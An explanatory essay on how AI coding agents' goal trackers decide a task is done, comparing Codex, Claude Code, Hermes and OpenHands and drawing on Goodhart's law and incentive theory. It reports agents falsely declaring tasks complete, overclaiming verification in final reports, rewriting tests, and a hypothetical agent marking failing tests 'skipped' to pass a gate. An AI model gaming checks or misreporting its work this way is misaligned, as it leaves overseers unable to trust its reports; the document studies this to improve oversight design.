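# Advisory and decisive metrics in tracking the goals of AI agents

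## What it means for a metric to advise or to decide

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that gives it files and tools, carries out the commands it produces, returns the results and repeats the cycle. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, calls this software the harness and treats the model and harness together as the agent. A long task produces many automated outputs about the work, such as test results, progress estimates and a second model's assessment of whether the job is finished. Some of these outputs only inform a person, who then decides what to do. Others directly cause the software to close the task, start another round of it or release the result.

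Suppose a company gives an agent the job of moving its billing service to a new software framework. By the next morning, all 142 tests pass, and a second language model, set up to check the agent's work, has returned the verdict "done". Nobody at the company has looked at the code yet. The company's software could show both results on a screen and do nothing more. It could also act on them without a person, by marking the migration as complete and stopping the agent, merging the new code into the main codebase, or deleting the old service. The test count and the verdict are the same in all these cases, and the only difference is what the company has allowed them to trigger.

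The *goal* is the lasting objective that the agent works toward, which in the example is a migrated billing service. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that in some products the text of the goal serves as both the agent's first instruction and the standard for completion. The *goal tracker* is the part of the system that stores the goal, records progress and determines whether work continues. A *signal* is any automated output about the work, and a *metric* is a signal expressed as a number or a pass/fail result. The second model in the example is a *judge model*, which assesses from the agent's output whether the work meets the goal. A *state change* is a change in the recorded status of the work or in the world outside the tracker, such as a release, a deletion or a payment.

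The test pass rate is also a *proxy*, something people measure in place of what they want. The company wants a billing service that works, and 142 passing tests are evidence of that only for the behaviour they check. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* suggests that "done" for a migration might mean that the new code passes its contract tests (tests of the behaviour that other software relies on) and that the old version can still be restored if something goes wrong. A pass rate of 100% could establish the first without showing whether the second is true. If the tracker records the goal as met when it is not, the result is a *false completion*.

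### The states of a goal

A tracker needs very few states. Four are enough for most purposes:

```
                    PAUSED
                    |    ^
             resume |    | pause
                    v    |
  set goal ----->   ACTIVE   ----- complete ----->   COMPLETE
                    |    ^   <----- reopen -------
              block |    | unblock
                    v    |
                    BLOCKED
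```

While a goal is active, the agent works in rounds, and after each round the tracker either starts another or moves the goal to another state. A goal is paused when someone stops it, and blocked when the agent cannot continue without something it lacks, such as a password or a decision about an ambiguous requirement. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a Chinese-language reading of one product's source code, finds the same four states plus two for exhausted budgets and usage limits. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracker that keeps a separate status for each requirement of a task, with "untrusted" as one possible value.

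A person or a component must make the final decision at each arrow in the diagram, and it usually isn't the same one for every arrow. In LangChain's *update_goal*, for instance, the agent can report itself blocked, but its report of "complete" only attaches evidence for a separate grading step. The user controls pausing and resuming.

### Advisory, gate and decisive

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, define authority as permission to turn a contribution or recommendation into a consequential decision or action. They add that authority is specific to the action, so permission to propose an experiment does not include permission to stop one. Applying this definition to signals gives three kinds of authority over a transition.

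An *advisory* signal is one that a person sees but that does not trigger a state change by itself. The rule for the state change does not include the signal, so the change may or may not happen whatever the signal's value.

A *gate* is a signal that prevents a state change while it reads "fail" but cannot cause the change by itself when it reads "pass".

A *decisive* signal triggers a state change without a person's decision. Once it takes a certain value, the transition follows.

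Human-factors researchers divide the same range into ten levels of automation, but these three are enough to describe what can happen when no one is watching.

Programmers already use the same test result in all three roles. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, automated tests attach their results to a proposed change to a codebase, called a "pull request". GitHub's *Status checks* describes these results as helping reviewers understand whether a change is ready to merge, which is an advisory role. If the owners of the codebase mark a check as required on a protected branch, the result becomes a gate, and the change cannot merge until the check passes. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes an option to merge the change automatically once all required reviews and checks pass. If the owners require checks but no human review, the code then merges when the last required test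 passes. Moving a result between these roles takes only a change of settings, with no improvement in the tests.

Whether a signal is decisive depends on whether anyone has to look at the particular case, here this migration, before it merges. The person who chose that setting decided in advance how to handle a class of cases, without seeing this one, so their choice doesn't count as a review of it.

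A signal that sets a default is easy to mistake for an advisory one. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) compares two workplaces that use the same AI recommendations. In one, staff can question a recommendation and a manager chooses whether to adopt it. In the other, the recommendation becomes the default assignment, and an employee who departs from it must give reasons. Both workplaces permit an *override*, which is a person's decision against what a signal recommends. But in the second, the recommendation takes effect unless someone overrides it, so the signal is decisive even if the workplace calls it advice.

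Gates can be decisive together even when none is enough alone. Suppose the tracker marks the migration complete when every test passes and the judge model returns "done". Each signal is only a gate, but the two together are decisive because the rule does not involve a person. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes a working system of this kind for agents that write computer-checked proofs. The proof file must first compile. A second check then looks for each requested theorem and confirms that its proof has the expected opening and closing words. When both checks succeed, the system records success. Adding gates may well make false completions rarer, but it does not add a person to the process, so readers cannot tell from the phrase "multiple checks" whether a person decides.

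The same system also discards its compile result whenever the agent edits the source. A signal describes the work at one moment, so a gate that accepts a test run from before the last edit is relying on results for an outdated version of the code.

One signal can have different authority over different arrows. In the migration, a failed test may block completion, but passing every test is not enough for completion. The same failed test may also start another round of work automatically, which makes it decisive over "continue" and a gate on "complete". The table shows one arrangement the company might choose.

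| Transition | Test pass rate | Judge model's verdict | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start another round | Decisive: any failure starts one | Decisive: "not done" starts one | May pause the agent |
| Mark the goal complete | Gate | Gate (with the tests, jointly decisive) | May reopen the goal |
| Merge the new code | Gate | Advisory | Decides |
| Delete the old service | Advisory | Advisory | Decides |

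Whether the pass rate is advisory therefore depends on the transition in question. The quality of the signal doesn't settle this either. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) treats correctness and authority as separate questions, since evidence may support an action without giving a system permission to take it, and a model may assign high confidence to a decision it isn't authorized to make. Even if all 142 tests and the judge model's verdict are right, the company might still want a person to choose the day its billing changes.

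### Where a signal comes from

Signals also differ in where they come from and whether they return to the agent. The agent produces some signals about its own work, such as a progress report or a closing statement that everything is finished. Others come from outside the agent, such as a test run on a separate machine, a judge model's verdict, or a customer's complaint. Some signals of either kind go back into the agent to guide what it does next.

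The agent's own report is the easiest of these to obtain and to connect to the tracker, and many agent frameworks do connect it. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, describe a case from a simulated telecom help desk where the task required a connection of at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the model called the function that declares the task done, and the software stopped.

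*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 tasks that agents had failed. In 35 of them the agent finished with a final report, and in every report it claimed to have verified every requirement. In three cases the agent had noticed a discrepancy during its own checks but attributed it to something outside the work, such as a fault in its test setup. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often final reports are wrong in general, but on these tasks the reports gave almost no warning of failure. This is partly because the agents never saw the benchmark's grading standard and had to invent their own.

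Self-reports can also err in the other direction. Wang and colleagues asked models to label the stage of a task in every message to the customer, and compared the labels with the true state of the simulation. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, named the right stage at nearly 90% of the checkpoints after completion but at only 6% to 12% of those in the middle of the work. The newer GPT-6 Astra was right at every mid-task checkpoint once the researchers had stripped away a formatting wrapper. It was right at only 48% of the checkpoints after completion, and its errors there always named an earlier stage. A tracker that relied on the older models' labels would usually be wrong about the stage of unfinished work, and one that relied on GPT-6 Astra's labels would often keep a finished task open. Wang and colleagues conclude that software should check such reports against independent evidence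 of the task's state, where it exists, and should not let the reports alone control the flow of work.

Several designers have drawn the same conclusion. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate ordinary screen interfaces, requires that the agent doing the work never certify its own completion. A separate verifier examines fresh screenshots without access to the agent's reasoning. It requires visible evidence that the agent made the intended change, because otherwise an agent could claim credit for a change that was already in place, and it confirms that protected fields have kept their values. Ma and colleagues divide the work among a manager, an executor and an auditor that can read the environment but not alter it. The tracker can change directly in response to the auditor's findings but never to the executor's claims. With Qwen 3.7-Plus playing every role, this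 arrangement raised the pass rate on a benchmark of long computer tasks from 51.8% to 80.7%. It is hard to say how much of that gain comes from the independent audit, since the design also gives the executor a fresh start in each round.

*Argus* (2026) is less strict. It lets an agent skip outside review on small, low-risk jobs if an automated check has passed and no policy requires independent review. The system then records that the verdict came from the agent's own review, so anyone who reads the record later can at least see who decided the task was finished.

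The line between inside and outside is less clear than these designs suggest. A judge model is separate from the agent, but if it sees only the agent's transcript, as in the goal feature that Anthropic documents for its coding agent, its verdict depends on evidence that the agent supplied. In the migration, the agent can probably edit the tests, and it reads their results after every run. GitHub's documentation gives two reasons to worry about relying on a required check: a skipped job counts as a success, and anyone with write access to the codebase, which often includes the agent, can set the state of any check. Once a signal guides the agent, the agent is working toward the signal as well as the goal, and it can improve the signal without getting closer to the goal.

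### Formal and actual authority

Formal authority is the right to decide, and actual authority is effective control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the second kind "real" authority and gives the example of outside examiners on a thesis jury who first look at the work once it is finished. They have the right to reject it, but by then they can usually do little except approve.

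The engineer who opens the billing migration in the morning may be in much the same position, with thousands of changed lines, a perfect pass rate and an "approve" button. Zheng and colleagues count approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice. The form of the signal also matters. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, call "decision support" a misnomer for most medical AI tools because they give doctors finished conclusions that compete with the doctors' own judgement. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes the related point that a system that selects managers' options and frames the trade-offs can gain actual authority while the managers keep the formal sign-off.

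### Three positions and the facts that divide them

Some people think metrics should only advise. They want a person to make every state change that matters, using the pass rate and the verdict to see where to look. Others think a good metric should decide, because a test applies the same standard at any hour and a reviewer who merely confirms its result adds delay and perhaps mistakes. A third group would assign authority separately for each transition, based on how often the signal is wrong, how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. They might accept a test result as enough to restart the agent overnight, but not to delete the old billing service.

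These positions depend partly on values, such as how much it matters that a named person is accountable for the outcome, and partly on three questions of fact.

The case for having a metric advise rather than decide depends partly on whether people who see a score make better decisions than they would by following it automatically. If an engineer catches migrations that pass every test but still break invoices, there is a strong case for keeping the engineer. But a company that insists on human decisions gives up accuracy for accountability if its engineers mostly override the tests when the tests are right.

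A metric may become less accurate once an agent is working toward it. Even if a test pass rate has been a reliable guide to code by programmers who wanted the software to work, that record is weaker evidence about code from an agent that was trying to make the tests pass. The case for a decisive metric depends on its accuracy under those conditions, and so does the case-by-case approach, which has to take the metric's error rate into account.

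An advisory score can become decisive in practice. If reviewers approve nearly everything that the judge model has marked "done", the model's verdict effectively determines what gets merged, even though nobody at the company chose it for that role or tested whether it was suitable.

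## How current agents decide that a goal has been reached

In the billing example, the company chose what its signals could trigger. When a company uses a coding agent's built-in goal command, the agent's developers have already made much of that choice. By late 2026, at least four agents had such a command: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Nous Research's Hermes, and OpenHands, a toolkit for building agents.

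The four commands work alike from the outside. The user types "/goal" and an objective, and the agent works in turns, each a stretch of reasoning and tool use that would normally end with control returning to the user. Programmers call this pattern a Ralph loop, and the commands differ mainly in what ends it. OpenAI released its version on 30 April 2026. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes it as looping until Codex evaluates the goal as complete or uses up its token budget (a limit on the text the model may process).

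These agents also change quickly. OpenAI turned goals on by default in Codex CLI version 0.133.0 on 21 May, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.133.0 Release Guide* (2026), and had reached version 0.170.0 by 18 November, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The most detailed accounts of how Codex handles goals come from people who read its source code in the spring and early summer, so some details below may have changed since.

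### The working model declares completion

In Codex, the model that does the work also declares it finished. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) describes the first version, which gave the model tools to create, read and update a goal. If the model called the update tool with the status "complete", the software closed the goal. The model could not pause or resume a goal, and the software enforced the budget. By June, according to *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, the model could also set the status to "blocked", but its instructions allowed this only after the same obstacle had recurred for at least three consecutive turns.

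The model is supposed to audit its work before it declares completion. When a turn ends with the goal still active and no user message waiting, the software adds a hidden message to the model's input. The message restates the objective, gives the remaining budget and describes the audit. In the June version, the model must treat completion as unproven, derive concrete requirements from the objective and check them against the current state of the work. The audit has to "prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work", and the model must not redefine success to fit what it has already built.

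An earlier wording of the prompt, which developers of other agents have copied, calls for a checklist that links every requirement to evidence. It also includes the instruction "Do not accept proxy signals as completion by themselves." Passing tests count only if they cover every requirement in the objective, so the model has to confirm what a test suite covers before relying on it. If the model is uncertain, it should treat the goal as not achieved.

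This instruction to the model is a sensible way to treat a test result, but the software does not enforce it. In patleeman's account, the software validates the update call, saves the new status and reports the tokens and time used, but does not run a test. Vaughan's *Goal Mode* (2026) accordingly defines an achieved goal as one that the agent "has self-assessed" as met. OpenAI tells users that Codex stops when it is confident it has reached the stopping condition, and that they should think of a goal as "a background task you don't need to monitor".

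The failed tasks described in the previous section are a reason to be cautious about the audit, since every final report on them claimed that the agent had verified every requirement. The audit prompt may well make such claims rarer, but by how much is unclear from the prompt alone. One user's complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, describes a way for the audit to fail. Codex had written tests that replaced real components with stand-ins, and the tests passed while the corresponding real request failed. The user suspected that Codex was overconfident in tests it had "generated against assumptions it also generated". One person's account of one project is little evidence of how often this happens. But whenever a model misreads a requirement and then writes the test for it, checking the requirement against that test will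 not expose the mistake.

### A second model reads the transcript

In Claude Code, a small, fast model separate from the working agent decides whether a goal has been reached. After each turn, it receives the user's condition and the conversation so far, and returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. If it is "met" or "impossible", the software clears the goal and records it as achieved or failed, without asking anyone to confirm.

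The evaluator runs no commands and opens no files, so Anthropic advises users to write conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate. "All tests in test/auth pass" works because the agent runs the tests and the result appears in the conversation. Anthropic also recommends stating how the agent should prove the result and what must not change along the way, such as other test files.

A limit on the length of the run works the same way. If a user adds "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, the agent reports its progress against that clause, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the clause has been met. The software counts the turns and displays the total, but it does not use that count to stop the loop.

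OpenHands also gives a transcript to a second model, the judge, and instructs it to look for authoritative evidence such as file contents, command output and test results. If something is missing, OpenHands sends the agent a list of the gaps and runs it again, up to a maximum number of rounds. The OpenHands developers write that an agent cannot finish just by claiming success, because the judge has to see passing output first. That holds if the judge follows its instructions, but the passing output may still come from tests that check too little.

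Developers can also call OpenHands' judging function outside the loop. The documentation suggests using it to build a status command or a "stop hook", which is code that runs when an agent is about to stop and can keep it working. The verdict would be advisory in the status command, where a person reads it, and decisive in the stop hook, where it would control whether the agent may finish. Claude Code also has stop hooks, which can run ordinary scripts, so a company can have software run the tests instead of relying on a model's reading of test output.

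### A command that must succeed first

Hermes has this kind of check built into its goal command. Without it, a judge model reads only the goal and roughly the last four kilobytes of the agent's latest reply, then returns "done", "continue", "blocked" or "wait". Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* includes a walkthrough in which the agent must create four small text files, one per turn. After the agent's reply correctly lists all four files as created, the judge closes the goal without checking the folder.

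The user can add what Nous Research calls a quality gate, which is a shell command that must finish with exit code 0, the usual code for success, before the goal can complete. The procedure at the end of each turn is:

1. The software runs the gates. If any of them fails, it does not call the judge model, and the exit code and the end of the command's output become the agent's next prompt.
2. If every gate passes, the judge model gives its verdict as usual.
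3. After a failure, the software runs the command again at the end of the next turn, on the files as they then are. By default it allows three retries per gate and then pauses the goal for a person to examine.

The software reruns the command itself, so the gate does not rely on an outdated result and the agent cannot pass the gate by misreporting the result.

A user can also make the judge stricter by writing a "completion contract" that states the outcome, the evidence that would prove it, what must not change, which files are in scope, and when the agent should stop and ask. The judge should then accept only concrete evidence, such as the result of a command. gu-log's *OpenAI's Codex Goals Guide* (2026), which summarizes guidance OpenAI published in May, describes Codex goals in similar terms. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) recommends treating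 the prompt as a set of success criteria.

Hermes can also draft the contract from a one-line objective. The agent starts its first turn immediately, though the user can read the contract and tighten it. The model that drafts the contract also judges the work later, so it applies its own standard for completion unless the user revises the draft.

### Errors, stalls and limits

When the completion check fails to run properly, these agents generally keep the goal open. If the call to Hermes' judge fails, Hermes treats the verdict as "continue". OpenHands treats the goal as incomplete if it cannot parse the verdict. After a dropped connection, Claude Code keeps the goal set, retries up to three times and then pauses, but it clears the goal after errors that the user has to fix, such as an exhausted credit balance. These rules prevent a network fault from producing a false completion, but they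 do not catch a judge model that returns a well-formed, confident and mistaken "done".

Keeping goals open costs money, so the loops need limits. Hermes pauses after 20 turns by default, and resuming resets the count to zero. Codex stops substantive work when it has spent the token budget, and the software prompts the model to summarize its progress and the remaining work. Shi's *Codex Source Dive (II)* explains why an exhausted budget has its own status, using the example of a checkout page whose response time has to fall below 120 milliseconds. If the agent has cut it from 180 to 130 when the budget runs out, it has to stop, but the goal is not complete. A tracker with only one status for stopped tasks could not distinguish this case from a completed goal.

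Codex and Claude Code also check whether the agent is producing text without acting. If an automatic turn involves no tool use, Codex suppresses the next one. Claude Code stops the loop after several such turns and returns control to the user with the goal still set. Tool use is only a proxy for progress, since an agent that ran the same failing test every turn would satisfy both rules.

Nous Research distinguishes two kinds of mistaken verdict. If the judge returns "continue" when the work is finished, the agent wastes turns until it reaches its budget. If the judge returns "done" when work remains, the user has to notice and send another message. Nous Research wrote the judge's instructions to make the second error rarer than the first. This seems right, because no later step in the loop would catch a premature "done".

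The table sets out what the main signals can trigger. A dash means that the signal has no direct role in that transition.

| Signal | Start another turn | Record the goal as met | Stop without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex: working model's status call | Gate | Decisive | Decisive ("blocked") |
| Codex: test results | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory |
| Codex: tool use in the last automatic turn | Gate | – | – |
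| Codex: tokens used | Gate | – | Decisive at the budget |
| Claude Code: evaluator's verdict | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive ("impossible") |
| Claude Code: test results in the conversation | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory |
| Hermes: shell command | Decisive on failure | Gate | Decisive when retries run out |
| Hermes: judge's verdict | Decisive | Decisive alone, a gate if the user has added shell commands | Decisive ("blocked") |
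| Hermes: turns used | Gate | – | Decisive at the limit |
| OpenHands: judge's verdict | Decisive | Decisive | – |
| OpenHands: rounds used | Gate | – | Decisive at the limit |

In Codex and Claude Code, the model decides whether a goal has been reached. Test results inform the model, and they also inform a person if one is watching. Calling the tests advisory therefore does not mean that a person makes the decision.

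### The billing migration in Codex and in Hermes

Suppose a company gives Codex this goal: "Move the billing service to the new framework. All tests must pass, and we must still be able to restore the old version." Once all 142 tests pass, the model begins its audit. It searches the code for remaining uses of the old framework and finds none. It already has the test output as evidence that the tests pass. It then finds a rollback script in the codebase and, without running it, counts it as evidence that the old version can be restored. The model declares the goal complete, and the software records this.

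The migration has changed a database table, and the script no longer works. The model wrongly reported the goal as complete because of what it accepted as evidence. Under the audit instructions, it should have checked the actual state of the system, and a more careful model might have tried the script on a copy. The software would have accepted the status call whether or not the model made these checks.

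Even a faultless audit could miss a different error. Suppose the old service rounds yen invoices to whole yen, under a rule that nobody wrote down or tested, and the new service doesn't. Rounding isn't in the text of the goal, so a checklist derived from that text probably won't include it.

Suppose the company uses Hermes, with the test suite as a quality gate. In the sixth turn, three tests fail. The agent cannot fix the code they test, so it marks them as "skipped". Test programs commonly return a success code when some tests are skipped, so the gate passes. The judge model then reads the end of the agent's latest reply, which describes a finished migration and a passing suite. It returns "done", and the software reports that the agent has achieved the goal.

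The shell command and the judge model are separate checks, but both can miss what the agent did to the test suite. The command shows only whether the suite passed. The judge could have detected the skipped tests only if the agent had mentioned them in the part of the reply that the judge receives.

The company could catch the skipped tests by adding a second gate that compares the test files with the originals and fails if any have changed. But moving to a new framework often means rewriting tests that call the old one, so the gate would also fail on legitimate work until its retries ran out and Hermes paused the goal. That might be acceptable, since an engineer would have to look at the altered tests before the work could continue.

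The rounding error would still get through. To find it, somebody would have to think of a new check, such as running last month's invoices through both services and comparing the totals. The company could then add that comparison as another gate.

### What the person still controls

In all four products, the user writes the objective. In the three that are finished applications, the user can also clear a running goal. Codex and Hermes have pause and resume commands. Codex lets the user edit the objective during the run, and Hermes lets the user add criteria that the judge must consider. In both, a new user message takes priority over the next automatic turn. Claude Code displays every verdict, and the user can see the reason for it with one keystroke.

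Most of these controls help only if somebody is there to use them, and OpenAI advises that nobody needs to be. Claude Code can also run a goal non-interactively, with a single command that runs the loop to its end unless someone interrupts the process.

Developers sometimes shift a decision from the user to the software, or back, in a new release. In Codex's first version, reopening a conversation reactivated a paused goal. Since version 0.133.0, a paused goal has stayed paused unless the user chooses otherwise, as Vaughan reports. The Codex app went in the other direction. According to Releasebot's notes, on 31 October it began to offer a choice between "Resume" and "Keep paused" for recent chats that a crash had interrupted. By 10 November it was resuming eligible chats automatically, so a company that relied on the prompt for human control would have lost it within ten days.

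The controls that matter most for the billing service are outside the goal command. A verdict of "met" changes the tracker's record and stops the loop. To merge code or delete a service, the agent has to run a command during a turn, and the product's permission settings determine whether it must ask first. OpenAI divides these settings for Codex into a sandbox, which limits what commands can do, and an approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask.

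In Claude Code, the goal command removes the prompts between turns, while auto mode removes the prompts before individual tool calls. Setting a goal does not change the permission mode, so in manual mode the agent still stops before any command that the settings don't already allow, which can include the test command. An overnight migration could therefore stall at its first test run, and Anthropic tells users who want unattended work to combine the two features.

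Without either kind of prompt, the checks on completion may come too late. If the billing goal ends with "and retire the old service" and the agent has the credentials, it could delete that service in its ninth turn. Hermes' gates and all three judge models run only after a turn has ended, so they could keep the goal open but could not restore the service.

To keep a person at that step, the company has to withhold the credentials or require approval for the deletion itself. Codex supports the second option through command rules that require fresh human approval, according to Releasebot's notes for version 0.167.0. Such a rule would stop the agent before the deletion even if every test had passed and the model was confident. The engineer would then decide, provided they read the request before approving it.

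## The case for keeping metrics advisory

People who want metrics to stay advisory would let a person refuse any important state change, even when the metrics are good. For example, an engineer who has to approve the deletion of the old billing service could refuse even if all 142 tests pass. Much of the case for this view comes from economics and statistics that predate AI agents, and some of it supports a narrower conclusion than its proponents draw.

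### Effort moves toward what is measured

In the early 1970s many central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had targeted. The economist Charles Goodhart responded that a pattern economists have found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", a remark that *Goodhart's law* (2018) recalls as a "humorous, throwaway line". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

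The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). He argued that the more people use an indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. This claim, known as Campbell's law, covers harm to the work as well as to the measure. In a school programme in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions from the final test. The scores no longer showed what the pupils knew, and the pupils had spent lessons memorizing answers.

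English hospitals did something similar when the government set a four-hour limit on waits in emergency departments. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* recounts Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's finding that hospitals brought extra staff into emergency departments while waits were being measured and cancelled scheduled operations elsewhere. They also kept patients queuing in ambulances until staff could see them within four hours of admission.

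Neither law gives a rule for how much should depend on a measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) derives one for an employee with several tasks. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured results. The employee will do a certain amount of work without any bonus and will divide that work as the employer asks. But if one task earns a bonus and another cannot be measured, an hour on the measured task always pays more, so the employee moves all effort there. If the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is zero, even if the employer can measure the other task well.

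For example, suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between passing tests and making the code maintainable, or easy for other programmers to understand and change. The tests don't measure maintainability. If both are essential, let the value of the work be √(*t* × *m*), where *t* is the effort spent on tests and *m* the effort spent on maintainability. If each is useful without the other, let the value be √*t* + √*m*.

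| Effort on tests | Effort on maintainability | Value if both are essential | Value if each is useful alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

If nothing depends on the tests, the company can ask the agent to split its ten units evenly and get a value of 5.0. With a strong reward for passing tests, the agent puts all ten units into the tests, and the value falls to zero. The value stays at zero even if the reward also leads the agent to put in twelve units, although that row would have the best test results in the table.

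Rewards look much better in the last column, where moving all effort to the tests lowers the value only from 4.5 to 3.2. If the agent would put in just four units without a reward, for a value of 2.8, then a reward that raised its effort to twelve units would be worthwhile, provided the extra effort had little downside. The case for a zero bonus therefore assumes that the unmeasured task is essential and that the agent will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

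The second assumption fits AI agents fairly well, since a language model will work on an instruction without pay. But the model may not divide its effort as asked. Its developers may have rewarded it for passing tests during training, and researchers have found coding agents rewriting tests to make them pass. The harness can also shift effort toward the tests. When Hermes runs a test suite as a quality gate, it sends each failure back to the agent as the next prompt, but it sends no similar feedback on maintainability unless the user has added a check for it.

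Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered tasks that compete less completely. Their example is a teacher whose pupils take exams in basic skills but not in higher-order thinking. The best bonus rate for basic skills is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the marginal cost of each task rises as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. In the denominator, r is the teacher's aversion to risk and σ₁² is the noise in the exam scores, so noisier scores justify a smaller bonus.

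C₁₂ matters most here. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and the tasks compete, with C₁₂/C₂₂ equal to 0.5, the numerator is 0.5. If each task makes the other easier, with a ratio of −0.5, the numerator is 1.5, and the bonus for the exam should be larger than if the tasks were unrelated. Both can happen in programming. Tidy code tends to make later tests easier to pass, especially on a long job. Code that handles only the exact inputs in a test is quick to write but makes the next change harder.

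Some evidence from business supports the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Franchisees own the restaurant's future value, so they have a reason to maintain the restaurant, which a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect. The pattern fits the theory, but franchisees and managers differ in other ways too.

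This argument holds even if the tests are correct, so better tests of the same behaviour would not answer it. A good measure of maintainability would answer it, as would separating the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. In the migration, one agent could translate routine functions until the tests pass while an engineer took responsibility for the design. The theory would then support a decisive metric for the agent's part.

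Another possible answer is to allow for gaming in advance. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, show how to construct a prediction rule that remains accurate when people manipulate its inputs. Their method tests each candidate rule on the data as people would alter it in response to that rule. This requires knowing how difficult each manipulation is. Nobody has reliable estimates of that for a coding agent, and a new model could make a difficult trick easy.

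Simply calling a metric advisory does not remove the pressure. If the engineer approves every migration that passes its tests and rejects every one that fails, the agent is under the same pressure as it would be with an automatic rule. The pressure falls only if the engineer's decision also depends on something the tests leave out.

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) examines how a firm can offset the distortions of an objective measure by basing part of a bonus on a manager's opinion of the work. But a court cannot check that opinion, so the employee has to trust the firm not to call good work bad to avoid paying the bonus.

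The firm will keep its promise only if the future relationship is worth more than the bonus it would save by breaking it. Suppose the bonus is 10, the relationship is worth 3 a year more than the firm's next-best arrangement, and the firm discounts the future at 20% a year. The relationship is worth 3/0.2 = 15, so the firm pays. If a better objective measure improves the next-best arrangement and reduces the difference to 1.5 a year, the relationship is worth only 7.5, and the firm gains by breaking its word. Baker and colleagues find that a nearly perfect objective measure can, for this reason, make agreements based on judgement impossible. They also show that in other circumstances a more accurate measure makes the relationship more valuable, which lets the firm put more weight on judgement.

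A company does not owe its AI agent a bonus, so it is not tempted to understate the agent's performance to avoid paying one, but it still needs a trustworthy judge. An engineer with a Friday deadline has a reason to call a doubtful billing migration finished, and the customers who will receive invoices from the new system cannot check that opinion. Human judgement corrects a distorted metric only if the person judging has little to gain from a particular answer, or at least has more to lose from a wrong one.

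### Choosing the best score

Scores can mislead even when nobody is trying to improve them. Suppose an agent makes several attempts at the migration overnight, and the software keeps the version that the judge model rates highest. That version is probably better than average, but its score is probably also too high. Manheim and Garrabrant call this "regressional Goodhart". They distinguish it from cases in which extreme scores fall outside the range where the metric was reliable, an intervention breaks the link between metric and goal, or someone with other aims exploits the metric.

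If the metric *M* equals the true value *V* plus independent noise, both follow normal distributions and both have an average of zero, then:

expected *V*, given *M* = *M* × variance of *V* / (variance of *V* + variance of noise)

When the value and the noise have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a version that scores 2 above average has an expected value only 1 above average. Eric Neyman uses this case in *How much do you believe your results*, where he corrects for the noise by halving the measured performance. A reader objected in the essay's discussion that this result depends on the noise being as large as the real differences. That is right, so a company needs to know how noisy its metric is. If the noise had a quarter of the variance of the value, the same score would imply an expected value 1.6 above average.

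The inflation appears even when all the options are equally good. *Optimizer's curse* gives an example from James Smith and Robert Winkler in which three options each have a true value of zero and each estimate has a standard error of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that option and expects its estimated value will, on average, get 0.85 less than expected.

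This argument for keeping a person in charge is weaker than it looks, because an engineer who picks the highest score gets the same inflated number as a program that picks it. In this model, the version with the highest score is still the best choice, and only the estimate of its value needs correcting. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest form to beat ("just use Bayes!"), though it adds that the calculation often isn't feasible. A company that wants an expected value of 2 could set its automatic threshold at 4. The argument therefore works against software that takes a score at face value, but not against a decisive metric with a suitable threshold.

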